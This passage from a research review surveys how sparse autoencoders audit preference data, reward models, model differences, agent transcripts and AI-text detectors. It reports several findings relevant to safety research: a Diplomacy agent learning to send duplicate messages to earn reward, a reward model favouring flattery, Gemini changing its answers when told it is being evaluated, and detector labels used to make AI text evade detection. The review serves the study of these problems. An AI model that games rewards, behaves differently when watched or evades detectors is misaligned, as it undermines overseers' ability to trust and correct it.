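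Movva and colleagues compared preferences across datasets by having a judge mark 10,000 pairs of answers per dataset for each of 12 general concepts. Several preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. An informal tone helped on LMArena but had the largest negative effect of all 12 concepts in PRISM.

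Developers often mix such datasets when they train a model, so the mixture may contain contradictory signals. But the team picked the concepts partly because they looked interesting, so the results can't show how common reversals are. They also can't show why a preference reverses, because the datasets differ in their raters, instructions, prompts and answers all at once.

The 34-point drop for sustainability may reflect answers that raised the subject when the user hadn't asked about it, rather than raters' indifference to the environment. One user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the losing answer opened with the need for sustainable fashion. Another wanted help building a website and got advice on hosting companies that use renewable energy. The raters' politics also make indifference a less likely explanation, since 75% of them placed themselves at the political centre or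 left. The label "sustainability" can therefore easily mislead when read without the pairs.

Raters probably objected to a theme nobody had asked for. In the same dataset, answers also did better when they did not emphasise technology (+19 points), community ties (+20) or economics (+14), which fits this explanation. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

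### Whether prompting finds the same preferences

Inverse Constitutional AI, a method by Findeis and colleagues (2025), prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain the rater's choice in individual pairs of responses. It then clusters the proposals and ranks them by having a language model apply them to the data. Movva and colleagues took the top ten concepts from each method on five datasets and counted how many significantly predicted raters' choices.

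| Dataset | WIMHF alone | Inverse Constitutional AI alone | WIMHF, joint regression | Inverse Constitutional AI, joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total (of 50) | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

The language model did better on PKU-SafeRLHF in the joint regression, which includes both methods' concepts. The overall comparison gives the SAE some advantage, because its concepts appear to have entered the regression as numerical latent values, while a judge marked the language model's concepts only as favouring A, B or neither.

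The methods also found different kinds of concepts. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broad principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and it missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena and the sustainability result. Prompting can still reveal the safety problem, since Zeng and colleagues (2025) prompted language models, clustered the outputs, and also found that many LMArena choices conflict with safety.

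Researchers can find some preferences without a discovery method. Chen and colleagues computed 12 features directly from the text of PRISM's answers. They found that length, formatting and refusal language predicted ratings at least as well as features designed to match the qualities participants said they valued. PRISM's survey had not asked about any of the three, but a researcher could easily have thought of them.

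### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used the same SAE design to compare the models' choices with those of humans. They combined 27,734 pairs from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment and collected choices from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

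Of the 32 latents, 18 had labels that passed the fidelity test, compared with four of 32 principal components. But the latents predicted GPT-5.1's choices with an AUC of only 0.61, while a neural network trained on those choices reached 0.81. Depending on the method and the model, zero to six of the concepts extracted from that network had an adequate label. The network received the prompts as well as the answers, so training on the choices doesn't fully explain its higher AUC.

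The latents confirmed that language models favour refusals more than people do. They also revealed a difference that nobody had set out to test. All three models preferred answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people preferred answers that were flexible and accepted uncertainty.

For legal advice on Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured answers about facts and formal procedures over answers that suggested lawsuits or surveillance equipment by about 16 points more than Reddit users did. A developer who used GPT-5.1 as the rater might therefore get a more cautious legal adviser than Reddit users would choose. However, GPT-5.1 agreed with the upvotes in only about 30% of the Reddit pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so these differences may partly reflect something unusual about the data.

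### Preferences that vary between raters

A dataset's average preference can hide disagreement. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues let the coefficient β vary between raters and estimated its spread. Raters disagreed most about formatting. The coefficient for prose over lists had an average of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, about twice that of any other concept. If individual coefficients follow a normal distribution, an average 0.9 standard deviations below zero still leaves a minority of raters with positive coefficients, and the team estimates that 18% prefer prose.

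Formatting is also fairly safe to personalise. Giving someone paragraphs instead of bullet points carries little risk, whereas adapting a chatbot's politics to each user could trap people in an echo chamber. The team fitted a general model to raters who had made few choices, then adjusted only the formatting coefficient for each of the more active raters. With 16 conversations per rater, this raised the AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those in which the two answers differed most in format worked better than choosing at random.

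Even this small gain may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much participants valued length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate these differences well. Personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of what participants had in common. An SAE helps mainly by letting the developer choose which preferences to personalise. Methods that adapt the whole reward model might predict better, but they could personalise its political preferences as well as its formatting preferences.

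### Prompts, correctness and causes

WIMHF does not give its SAE the prompt, arguing that answers often imply it, as when an answer begins by restating the user's budget for a trip to Rome. Adding prompts to an embedding-based predictor, in a way that let them interact with the answers, raised its average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726, although the gain on HH-RLHF was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674.

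A small average gain in prediction can still matter for interpretation. The value of mentioning sustainability depends entirely on the question, but the regression gives it a single coefficient, so an auditor who reads only that coefficient would miss the dependence.

The team removed mathematics and coding questions because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. Two proofs that differ in one wrong step have nearly the same embedding, so the difference between their embeddings gives the SAE little information. The audit therefore can't show whether raters notice errors or reward confident but wrong answers, which would be among the most important things to know about data used to train a chatbot.

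The expressed preferences are also associations between features of the answers and raters' choices. LMArena's raters may have liked the information in a well-formatted answer more than its headings. This matters a great deal for deciding what people want, but less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because the model can learn any feature that predicts the choices, whether or not raters cared about it.

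### SAEs inside reward models

An audit of preference data shows what a reward model could learn from it. To see what it did learn, researchers can train an SAE on the reward model's own hidden states. At the last layer, the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state x. With w for the list of weights, and zᵢ and dᵢ for each latent's activation and direction, the SAE's reconstruction of x gives

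reward ≈ Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + constant

A latent's contribution to the reward is its activation multiplied by w · d, where w is the reward head's weight vector and d is the latent's decoder direction. For example, a refusal latent with an activation of 2 and a w · d of −0.3 lowers the reward by 0.6. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, calculates w · d for every latent. These contributions don't explain the part of the reward that comes from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. For earlier layers, where the formula doesn't apply, researchers can remove a latent and measure how the reward changes.

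An early attempt in 2024 applied sparse autoencoders to six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using pairs from HH-RLHF. It found preferences that developers would not have wanted. Latents for web addresses and for "I don't know" lowered the reward. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer raised its reward, as did telling users that they were right. These were experiments on the reward model, so they show that the phrases caused the change in reward, but removing the latents usually accounted for only part of that change.

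The reward model's penalty for web addresses appears to come from HH-RLHF's training pairs, where "https://" appears only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. Comparing word frequencies could have revealed this imbalance without an SAE, but not that the reward model had learned it. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made another early attempt at such an audit, with much smaller models.

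Later projects mostly built SAEs into new reward models. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model at the last token of each sentence. Their reward model, SARM, omits all later layers and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the SAE's latents. Training on preference data adjusts these weights and the layers below the SAE, but not the SAE's encoder.

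The larger version of SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, slightly ahead of the 71.8 of a conventional reward model based on a Llama model of similar size. Its interpretability therefore didn't reduce accuracy in this test. Initialising the encoder with random weights instead of the SAE's lowered the score to 68.4.

But the latents that the team presents reveal no unexpected preferences. Those for calculations and ethical considerations have positive weights, and those for offensive language and harmful advice have negative ones. Multiplying the weight of one safety latent raised the rewards of safe answers and left those of other answers almost unchanged. The latents therefore give developers a way to explain and adjust a score.

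In the examples behind the labels, the latent labelled as ethical considerations is also active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Its positive weight may therefore reward a stock closing line as well as ethical advice. The label omits the closing line, and Zhang and colleagues did not report testing how well their labels predict activations on new texts.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared preferred with rejected answers, as in dataset diffing, and kept the 128 latents most associated with each. They then measured how far a language model's hidden state points along each latent's direction and trained a small network to turn these 256 measurements into a reward.

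With about 1,000 training examples per task, SparseRM had the highest accuracy of the tested reward models on truthfulness and beat most of them on safety. It trained less than 1% as many parameters as the others. These results show that SparseRM can predict known qualities with little data and few trained parameters. One of its top latents was about untrue remarks, as expected in a model built to judge truthfulness. SparseRM's score is also harder to trace than SARM's, because every direction contributes a value for every text and the network can combine these values in complicated ways.

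Several other projects also start from a known concern. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks for latents related to safety. *SteerRM* (2026) compares answers written in different formats to find latents that respond to formatting, then suppresses them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to isolate features that make a reward model's preferences inconsistent when someone rephrases a text without changing its meaning.

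*RewardExplainer* (2026) does not use an SAE, but it comes closer to discovering biases. It generates explanations for a reward model's scores and tests them on altered versions of the answers. From just 50 pairs, it identified six possible biases, including higher scores for prestigious language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. No comparison has shown that an SAE inside a reward model finds more such biases than a language model given the reward model's scores.

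### Good reasoning or a complete answer

Researchers can also search for latents that predict rewards. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model writes many solutions and each receives a score. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring solutions through Llama 3.1 8B. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the model's hidden states, hoping to find latents for good reasoning.

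The team measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap completely and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The score was 0.005 with all latents and 0.79 after the team kept only the latents that differed between the groups and projected them onto a map. The second score is inflated because the team selected and tested the latents on the same solutions.

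The team then tested simpler explanations. A classifier that used only words and short phrases separated high-scoring from low-scoring solutions with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out data. One that used three features of form (length, whether the reasoning section was properly closed, and whether the final answer was in a box) reached 0.70 in cross-validation. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-scoring solutions and 69% of the low-scoring ones. The supposed signal of good reasoning largely reflected whether the model had finished its answer.

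This unexpected finding came from word counts and simple checks of form, which the team ran because of a misleading result from its SAE. A ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the solutions did not separate the groups (silhouette score 0.01). The team concludes that its own SAE had fitted the particular solutions in its training data.

Completeness may not be the full explanation either. When the team removed words related to the answer's format, the word-based classifier's cross-validated AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, so the two groups also differed in other vocabulary, perhaps because they contained different kinds of problem. The team also trained its SAE for only 500 steps on batches of 16, which is very little for 16,384 latents. An SAE trained for longer might find latents that still predict the score among solutions of similar length that all end in a boxed answer.

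## Comparing language models by the text they write

A benchmark measures how well a language model does on tasks chosen in advance. It can't reveal a change that nobody thought to test for, such as a new version's tendency to end its answers with an offer of more help. In model diffing, researchers look for such changes by giving two or more models the same prompts and looking for systematic differences between the answers. SAEs are well suited to this because the differences are concepts that researchers don't know in advance.

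The reader model does not have to be the one that wrote the answers, so an analyst can compare any systems whose answers are available, including closed models that can be used only through a website or API. Comparing hidden states would require access to the internals of each model being compared.

### What the SAE found in chatbot answers

Jiang and colleagues collected answers from ten leading models of 2025 to 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot comparison website. They used dataset diffing to look for ways in which each of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the other nine models. The figures below come from the LLM judge's final check.

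Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next highest model. The paper also reports that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 points more often than the other models. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket before that question, answered it under different readings and asked for more context.

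The size of the ambiguity finding depends on its wording. In the full list of hypotheses, the one about asking for more context has a difference of 46 points, while those about disclaimers and admitting a possible misunderstanding have differences near 20 points.

The team also compared LLaVA-Next, which handles images as well as text, with Vicuna-7B, the language model it was built from. On 1,000 chat prompts, LLaVA-Next more often inserted stray words such as "everybody" or "nobody" (+8.6 points) and was more often sarcastic (+5). After declining one sexual request, it added "nobody likes a dirty talker". The comparison doesn't show what in the training caused these differences.

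Another test compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses to 2,000 programming problems with and without a system prompt. Adding the prompt "[You are being evaluated]" led to more structured thinking (+19 points) and more formal definitions in an academic tone (+18). The prompt "[You are being deployed in production]" had a similar effect. Step-by-step breakdowns became 22 points more common with the evaluation prompt and 18 points more common with the deployment prompt. Much of the change may therefore come from adding any prompt of this kind, rather than from telling the model it is being evaluated.

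To study change over time, Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 chat prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept the latents that became more common with every release and relabelled the 50 with the largest increases. The judge confirmed that each generation gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs. Personalised offers of further help appeared with GPT-4.1. Some of these increases could be due to longer answers, because the team did not adjust for length.

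The team also looked for pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that occurred together more often in newer models. From about 70 such pairs it picked one, largely out of interest, which suggested that newer models personify objects more when a user asks for role-play. It then tested this on 185 new role-play prompts. Personification rose over the generations, and GPT-5 personified objects in almost every answer. This is stronger evidence than the other comparisons, in which the judge marked the same answers that had suggested the hypotheses. However, GPT-4o wrote the new prompts and was told to encourage immersive storytelling, which may itself lead models to personify objects.

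### Whether a language model finds the same differences

Jiang and colleagues ran the same comparisons with their language-model methods, which cluster or summarise lists of differences written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the largest difference that the judge confirmed for each method, in percentage points.

| Target | SAE | Clustered lists | Summarised lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 46 | 46 | 18 |
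| GPT-OSS-120B | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 13 | 8 |
| LLaVA-Next | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, evaluation prompt | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deployment prompt | 18 | 18 | 16 |

Clustering also found Grok-4's invitations to continue and GPT-OSS-120B's frequent use of tables. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both the SAE and clustering produced hypotheses about how answers began. The clustering hypothesis was that the openings were engaging, reassuring or appreciative, while the SAE hypothesis was that the model began by enthusiastically agreeing to help, with phrases such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!". The SAE hypothesis was more exact and gave a difference almost four times as large, presumably because the clustering hypothesis also fitted many other models' openings.

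The SAE's hypotheses also had a larger difference on average. In the comparisons of ten models, they passed the judge's check more often and covered more of the answers in which the target stood out. With only two sets of answers to compare, the methods were about equal on both measures, though the SAE sometimes had slightly lower coverage. Jiang and colleagues accept that language models remain useful in these simpler cases.

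The language-model methods used two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE, with the larger difference in the comparisons of ten models. For those comparisons, the SAE used 3.5 million tokens and the language-model methods used 25 to 28 million. For LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, the SAE used 0.7 million and the language-model methods used 1.3 to 1.7 million.

The baseline may have had difficulty with ten models partly because its instructions limited it to properties of the target's answer that none of the other answers to the same prompt had. Suppose the target model offers further help in 60% of its answers and each of the nine other models does so in 10%. If the models make these offers independently, at least one of the nine makes an offer on 61% of prompts (1 − 0.9⁹). The baseline would then exclude most of the target's offers, despite the 50-point difference. The SAE method avoids this problem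 by comparing how often a property occurs across all of each model's answers.

Kempf and colleagues challenged the SAE's advantage directly, with an improved language-model baseline and new criteria. (Neel Nanda, a researcher known for work on interpretability, is an author of both studies.) They generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested them on answers to 500 others. For each held-out prompt, a judge decided which of two answers fitted a hypothesis better, or that neither did, without knowing which model the hypothesis favoured. The team scored hypotheses on five criteria:

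- Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picked either answer.
- Accuracy is the share of those picks that matched the predicted model.
- Interestingness is the average rating from three language models, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- Abstraction, rated in the same way, is low for a hypothesis about punctuation and high for one about reasoning or attitude.
- Acceptance rate is the share of a method's hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original answers.

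Frequency and accuracy separate two things that a difference in shares combines. With this kind of judge,

difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right has an average difference of 10 points, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. A developer looking for a rare but dangerous behavior would want the first kind, but couldn't identify it from the average difference alone.

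The team compared the two pairs of models with planted behaviours described earlier and a third pair, two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Accuracy averaged above 87% for both methods on the planted behaviours. On the Gemini versions, it was 72% for the SAE method and 63% for the language-model method. Frequency and interestingness were similar overall, and the language-model method usually had a higher acceptance rate.

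The clearest gap was in abstraction, where the language model's hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 and the SAE's between 2.4 and 3.5. The examples below show why. The first two describe the model that researchers trained to give risky financial advice, and the others the newer Gemini version.

| Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3% | 2.7 | 5.0 |
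| SAE | gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often as a simplified or overconfident solution | 97% | 17% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Language model | uses tables to organise information | 97% | 11% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| SAE | uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 96% | 9% | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The two hypotheses about tables describe the same change. The team confirmed it by searching for table syntax, and found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. For most purposes the language model's wording is more useful. But on harmful advice, the SAE's hypothesis applied to five times as many prompts and described how the model made bad advice persuasive.

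Each method also found things that the other missed. Only the SAE explicitly identified the newer Gemini's greater use of mathematical notation. It missed that both specially trained models invented facts more often, which the language model found. It also missed the financial model's shorter answers, but it found shorter answers in the other specially trained model through activity around the end-of-text marker.

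These results conflict less than they appear to. Jiang and colleagues found the SAE's clearest advantage when comparing ten models, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared only two at a time. The studies also used different criteria to judge hypotheses. A narrow hypothesis can produce a large difference in shares but gets a low abstraction rating. That rating does not measure quality, a caveat included in the instructions to the rating models.

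Kempf and colleagues also changed the methods. Jiang and colleagues always formed ten clusters, but Kempf and colleagues let the algorithm determine the number. They also removed the models' names from the descriptions before clustering and dropped any cluster in which less than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model. They gave the SAE's reader the prompt along with the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend. Finally, they used the SAE method to generate 40 hypotheses instead of ten.

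For comparing two models, a language model that reads the answers is a sensible first choice, and an SAE can add details about wording and format. For comparing many models, an SAE still costs less and appears to be more precise, but Kempf and colleagues did not test their improved baseline on that task.

Both methods depend on the prompts. Only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out the planted assumption that users are women, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers to those prompts assumed a female user.

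### Where one model predicts text better than another

Researchers can also compare models on existing text by the probability each one gives to the next word. The usual summary is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. But an average over millions of words can hide a model's particular strengths.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used an SAE to find those strengths. For each word, they joined a 768-number embedding of the word in its context to the probabilities that two models gave it. They scaled up the probabilities to make 70% of the vector's total magnitude, because two numbers among 770 would otherwise have had little influence. They then trained an SAE with 3,000 latents on about 80 million words from books, websites, code and academic papers.

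Each latent groups words that resemble one another in context and in how well the models predict them. Tjuatja and Neubig kept a latent if the median gap between the probabilities the two models gave its words exceeded 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically at least 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the latents, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad labels.

They compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at predicting unusual spelling and dialect. For example, when an old or informal text had "wood" for "would", the larger OLMo typically gave that spelling almost five times the probability the smaller one did. The absolute gap was only about 3 percentage points, because both models gave the spelling a low probability.

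Training Llama 2 7B for chat raised its perplexity from 9.9 to 13.9, which suggests it had become worse at predicting text. But 17 of the 26 latents that passed the filters corresponded to text that the chat version predicted better, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" after "if you". Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost equal perplexity, but comparing them produced the largest number of distinct differences.

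The researchers generated 500 texts from each of the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models to see whether such differences carry over to what models write. They tested eight predictions about how often certain strings would appear. Six were significant at the 5% level, but only three would pass a Bonferroni correction. The string "morrow" appeared in none of these texts, but in a larger set of 5,000, Llama wrote "to-morrow" 20 times and OLMo never did.

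This check is important because Tjuatja and Neubig measured the gaps in probability on the same words they used to train the SAE, so the gaps could be smaller on new text. Some latents also reflect quirks of the corpus. Four of the five latents that favoured the smaller OLMo were about notes on original illustrations in digitised books. The method also needs the models' probabilities, which companies often withhold for closed models. The study did not compare the method with a simpler way of grouping words.

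### Transcripts of agents in training

A model's behaviour also changes during training, and the records of it can be too long for anyone to read. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They trained a Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Two runs produced 6,400 game records of about 50,000 tokens each.

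For the main analysis, the team passed 900 records from the successful run through Gemma 3 27B and an SAE with 262,000 latents. They then looked for latents whose activity in the agent's own output rose or fell over training. Many of these latents were uninformative on their own, so a language model combined related ones into broader hypotheses, such as that the agent increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona. In a rival method, one language model summarised the games and another proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

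An LLM judge then saw one excerpt from early in training and one from late in training, and had to tell which was which, both with and without a hypothesis. By the team's count, 26 of 29 hypotheses from grouped latents significantly helped the judge, compared with nine of 20 from single latents and three of 14 from the summaries. But the examples the team lists for single latents and summaries all have p-values above 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with the counts of nine and three.

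The test also favoured the SAE because each excerpt was only 250 tokens long, and one of the two came from a passage that matched the hypothesis. A summary can describe a pattern that develops over a whole game, such as a growing alliance against Germany, but a short excerpt may not show it.

People judged the hypotheses differently. Three developers of the training environment rated 90% of the summariser's hypotheses as helpful, compared with 85% for grouped latents and 63% for single ones. When 32 volunteers tried the early-or-late task, accuracy rose with seven of 12 hypotheses from grouped latents and one of six from the summaries. A hypothesis about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. The result for any one hypothesis is uncertain because the 277 responses were spread over 18 hypotheses, but the study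 shows that a hypothesis can seem helpful to experts without helping volunteers classify texts.

The SAE also led the team to discover that the agent, which earned a small reward for each message, had learned during training to send duplicates. While investigating this, the researchers found that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Counts from a text search confirmed both trends.

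A latent for the command that ends a phase of the game differed between the successful and unsuccessful runs at step 6, three steps before the rewards diverged. Counting uses of the command would probably have given the same warning, but only if someone had already suspected that the command mattered. The comparison covers only one run of each kind, so it can't show how reliable such a warning is.

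Yan and colleagues then added ten of the SAE's hypotheses to an untrained agent's instructions, and its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006 from ten games with the hypotheses and ten without. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, ten games in each condition would give a p-value slightly above 0.05, and the reported value would fit 20 games in each.

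### What gives away AI-written text

An analyst can also compare text written by models with text written by people. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) trained a detector on human-written and AI-written texts and fitted SAEs to its hidden states. It kept only latents with reliable labels and used a lasso to predict whether a human or an AI wrote each text. Kuznetsov and colleagues had related SAE latents to AI-written text in 2025, but they did not check how accurate the labels were.

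One dataset contains peer reviews for two machine learning conferences and AI-written counterparts. The table lists some of the most informative latents and the number of reviews in which each was active.

| Label | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| the word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| the word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| double colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 78,205 | 10,209 |
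| "seem" or "seems" when giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "see" when directing the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |

A comparison of word frequencies would have found "potential" and "thorough". This fits the earlier result that counted features could classify these reviews almost perfectly. The latent for "see" is more specific than a word count, because its label covers only one use of the word.

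To test whether the labels describe what drives the detector's score, the team had a language model rewrite texts to remove one labelled property at a time. The resulting change in score correlated well with the latent's calculated contribution on peer reviews (0.69 to 0.81) and less well on texts from many genres (0.36 to 0.62).

The team then tried to make AI-written texts pass as human-written. A plain request to make a text sound more human changed the detector's classification in at most 8.7% of cases. When the request listed the latents that had led the detector to flag the text, and the team repeated the process three times, the classification changed in 60% to 100% of cases. The labels therefore identify much of what the detector relies on, so they can also help people evade it.

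Researchers disagree about whether formatting should count as evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues recommended removing formatting features as spurious. The team behind the detector replies that a formatting habit can be a legitimate sign of AI writing if it persists across contexts. But on the collection with many genres, the strongest latents from a general-purpose SAE included ones for HTML attributes and standard wording from software licences. These probably reflect differences in the kinds of document in the collection's human and AI-written halves, so it would be wrong to report them as habits of AI writing.

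## Clustering and retrieving texts by a chosen property

An analyst sometimes knows which property of the texts matters but not what forms it takes. For example, a developer might want to sort a chatbot's answers by tone without knowing which tones the chatbot uses. The usual tool is clustering, which groups similar texts, but the groups depend on what counts as similar.

### Why ordinary embeddings group texts by subject

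Similarity between text embeddings mostly reflects subject. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) tested this on 62,899 documents that language models had written to specified subjects, genres, registers (such as casual or technical) and regions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well clusters match the true categories, where 0 is a random grouping and 1 is a perfect one. The best of 25 methods scored 0.52 for subject, 0.09 for genre, 0.07 for register and 0.01 for region.

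The embeddings do contain other information. In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) trained simple classifiers on embeddings of New York Times articles to identify the country where the news happened, with 94% to 96% accuracy. But training a classifier requires labelled examples. Without them, an analyst can't pick out the part of the embedding that represents the country, because the embedding's individual entries have no meaning that can be named.

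### How filtering the latents changes similarity

The entries of an SAE embedding do have labels, so an analyst can keep the relevant ones and drop the rest. Jiang and colleagues call this targeted clustering:

1. Describe the property in one or more phrases, or have a language model suggest them.
2. Keep the latents whose labels are closest to those phrases, such as the nearest 100 for each phrase.
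3. Binarise the remaining entries and compute the Jaccard similarity of every pair of texts. This is the number of latents active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which looks for groups of texts that are more similar to one another than to the rest.
5. Have a language model describe each cluster, using its most typical texts and the latents that distinguish it from the other clusters.

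The second step uses ordinary text embeddings to compare labels with the request. This works because a label such as "sarcastic tone" is about the tone itself.

In this invented example, text 1 is a sarcastic laptop review, text 2 is a measured laptop review and text 3 is a sarcastic hotel review.

| Latent | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptops | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| battery life | 1 | 1 | 0 |
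| prices | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hotels | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| breakfast | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sarcasm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| exaggeration | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| measured tone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With all eight latents, texts 1 and 2 share three of the six latents active in either, for a similarity of 0.50. Texts 1 and 3 share one of seven, for a similarity of 0.14, so clustering would group texts 1 and 2, the two laptop reviews. If the analyst keeps only the last three latents, texts 1 and 2 share none and their similarity falls to 0. Texts 1 and 3 share one of two, for a similarity of 0.50, so clustering would instead group these two sarcastic reviews.

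### Clustering experiments

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on 960 news paragraphs written by a language model. The paragraphs varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style (factual or narrative) and whether they focused on the past, present or future. The SAE could group them by any of the four properties. The baselines were an ordinary embedding model and Instructor, a model from 2023 that accepts an instruction about what to represent. Both grouped the paragraphs by topic regardless of which property was requested.

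The next test used 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The team kept the 500 latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" and used them to group the solutions into three clusters. To measure accuracy, the team had a language model assign each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model assigned back to it.

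| Method | Cluster | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | time, distance and speed | 0.42 |
| | costs and purchases | 0.94 |
| | counting objects | 0.98 |
| Instructor | time and duration | 0.52 |
| | financial problems | 0.98 |
| | counting physical objects | 0.88 |
| SAE | procedures with "First" and "Then" | 0.75 |
| | explanations with "so" and "since" | 0.55 |
| | direct calculation | 0.73 |

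Only the SAE grouped the solutions by how they were written, even though the team had prompted Instructor to represent the style of reasoning. The SAE's clusters were only slightly more compact than random groups when measured with ordinary embeddings, so clustering those embeddings would probably not find them.

The best subject clusters were more accurate, but an analyst can't use them to answer a question about reasoning. Styles also overlap more than subjects do, since one solution can contain both "First" and "so". All three SAE clusters were more accurate than the one in three expected from guessing, but between a quarter and almost half of the solutions in them did not best fit their own cluster's description. An analyst could use these clusters to discover which styles exist, but should have an LLM judge mark each solution before reporting how common each style is.

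Results on film descriptions were weaker. Clustering on all latents grouped the descriptions by how they were written, such as whether they began by naming the main character. When Jiang and colleagues asked for clusters based on how the characters were described, accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.71 across five clusters. Guessing would give 0.20, so at least one cluster's description was no help in identifying it.

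Neither the SAE nor the embeddings reproduced human sentiment or emotion labels on tweets, even when the team tried different phrases and numbers of latents. One reason is that Jaccard similarity gives every latent equal weight. If an SAE has many latents for sadness and few for surprise, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness rather than sadness from surprise.

Newer embedding models may also follow instructions better than Instructor. Luo and Chatziafratis tested whether instructions could make embeddings of customer messages reflect either the customer's emotion or what the customer wanted. On a scale where 100 means ignoring the instruction and 200 means always following it, models trained without instructions scored 100, while Qwen3-Embedding, which was trained with them, scored 190. Nobody has repeated the GSM8K comparison with one of these newer models.

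Another option is to have a language model summarise the requested aspect of each text, then cluster embeddings of the summaries. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) uses this to learn how to adapt ordinary embeddings to an instruction. Clustering summaries should work for any property that a language model can describe, even if the SAE has no latent for it, but the model has to read the texts again for each new property.

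A very small SAE can also do the clustering itself. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents on a model's hidden states for sentences from its reasoning. With so few latents, an SAE has to capture the broadest differences between sentences, so each latent can serve as a category of reasoning. The analyst doesn't have to choose latents by their labels, but can't specify the property in advance.

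### Searching with latents

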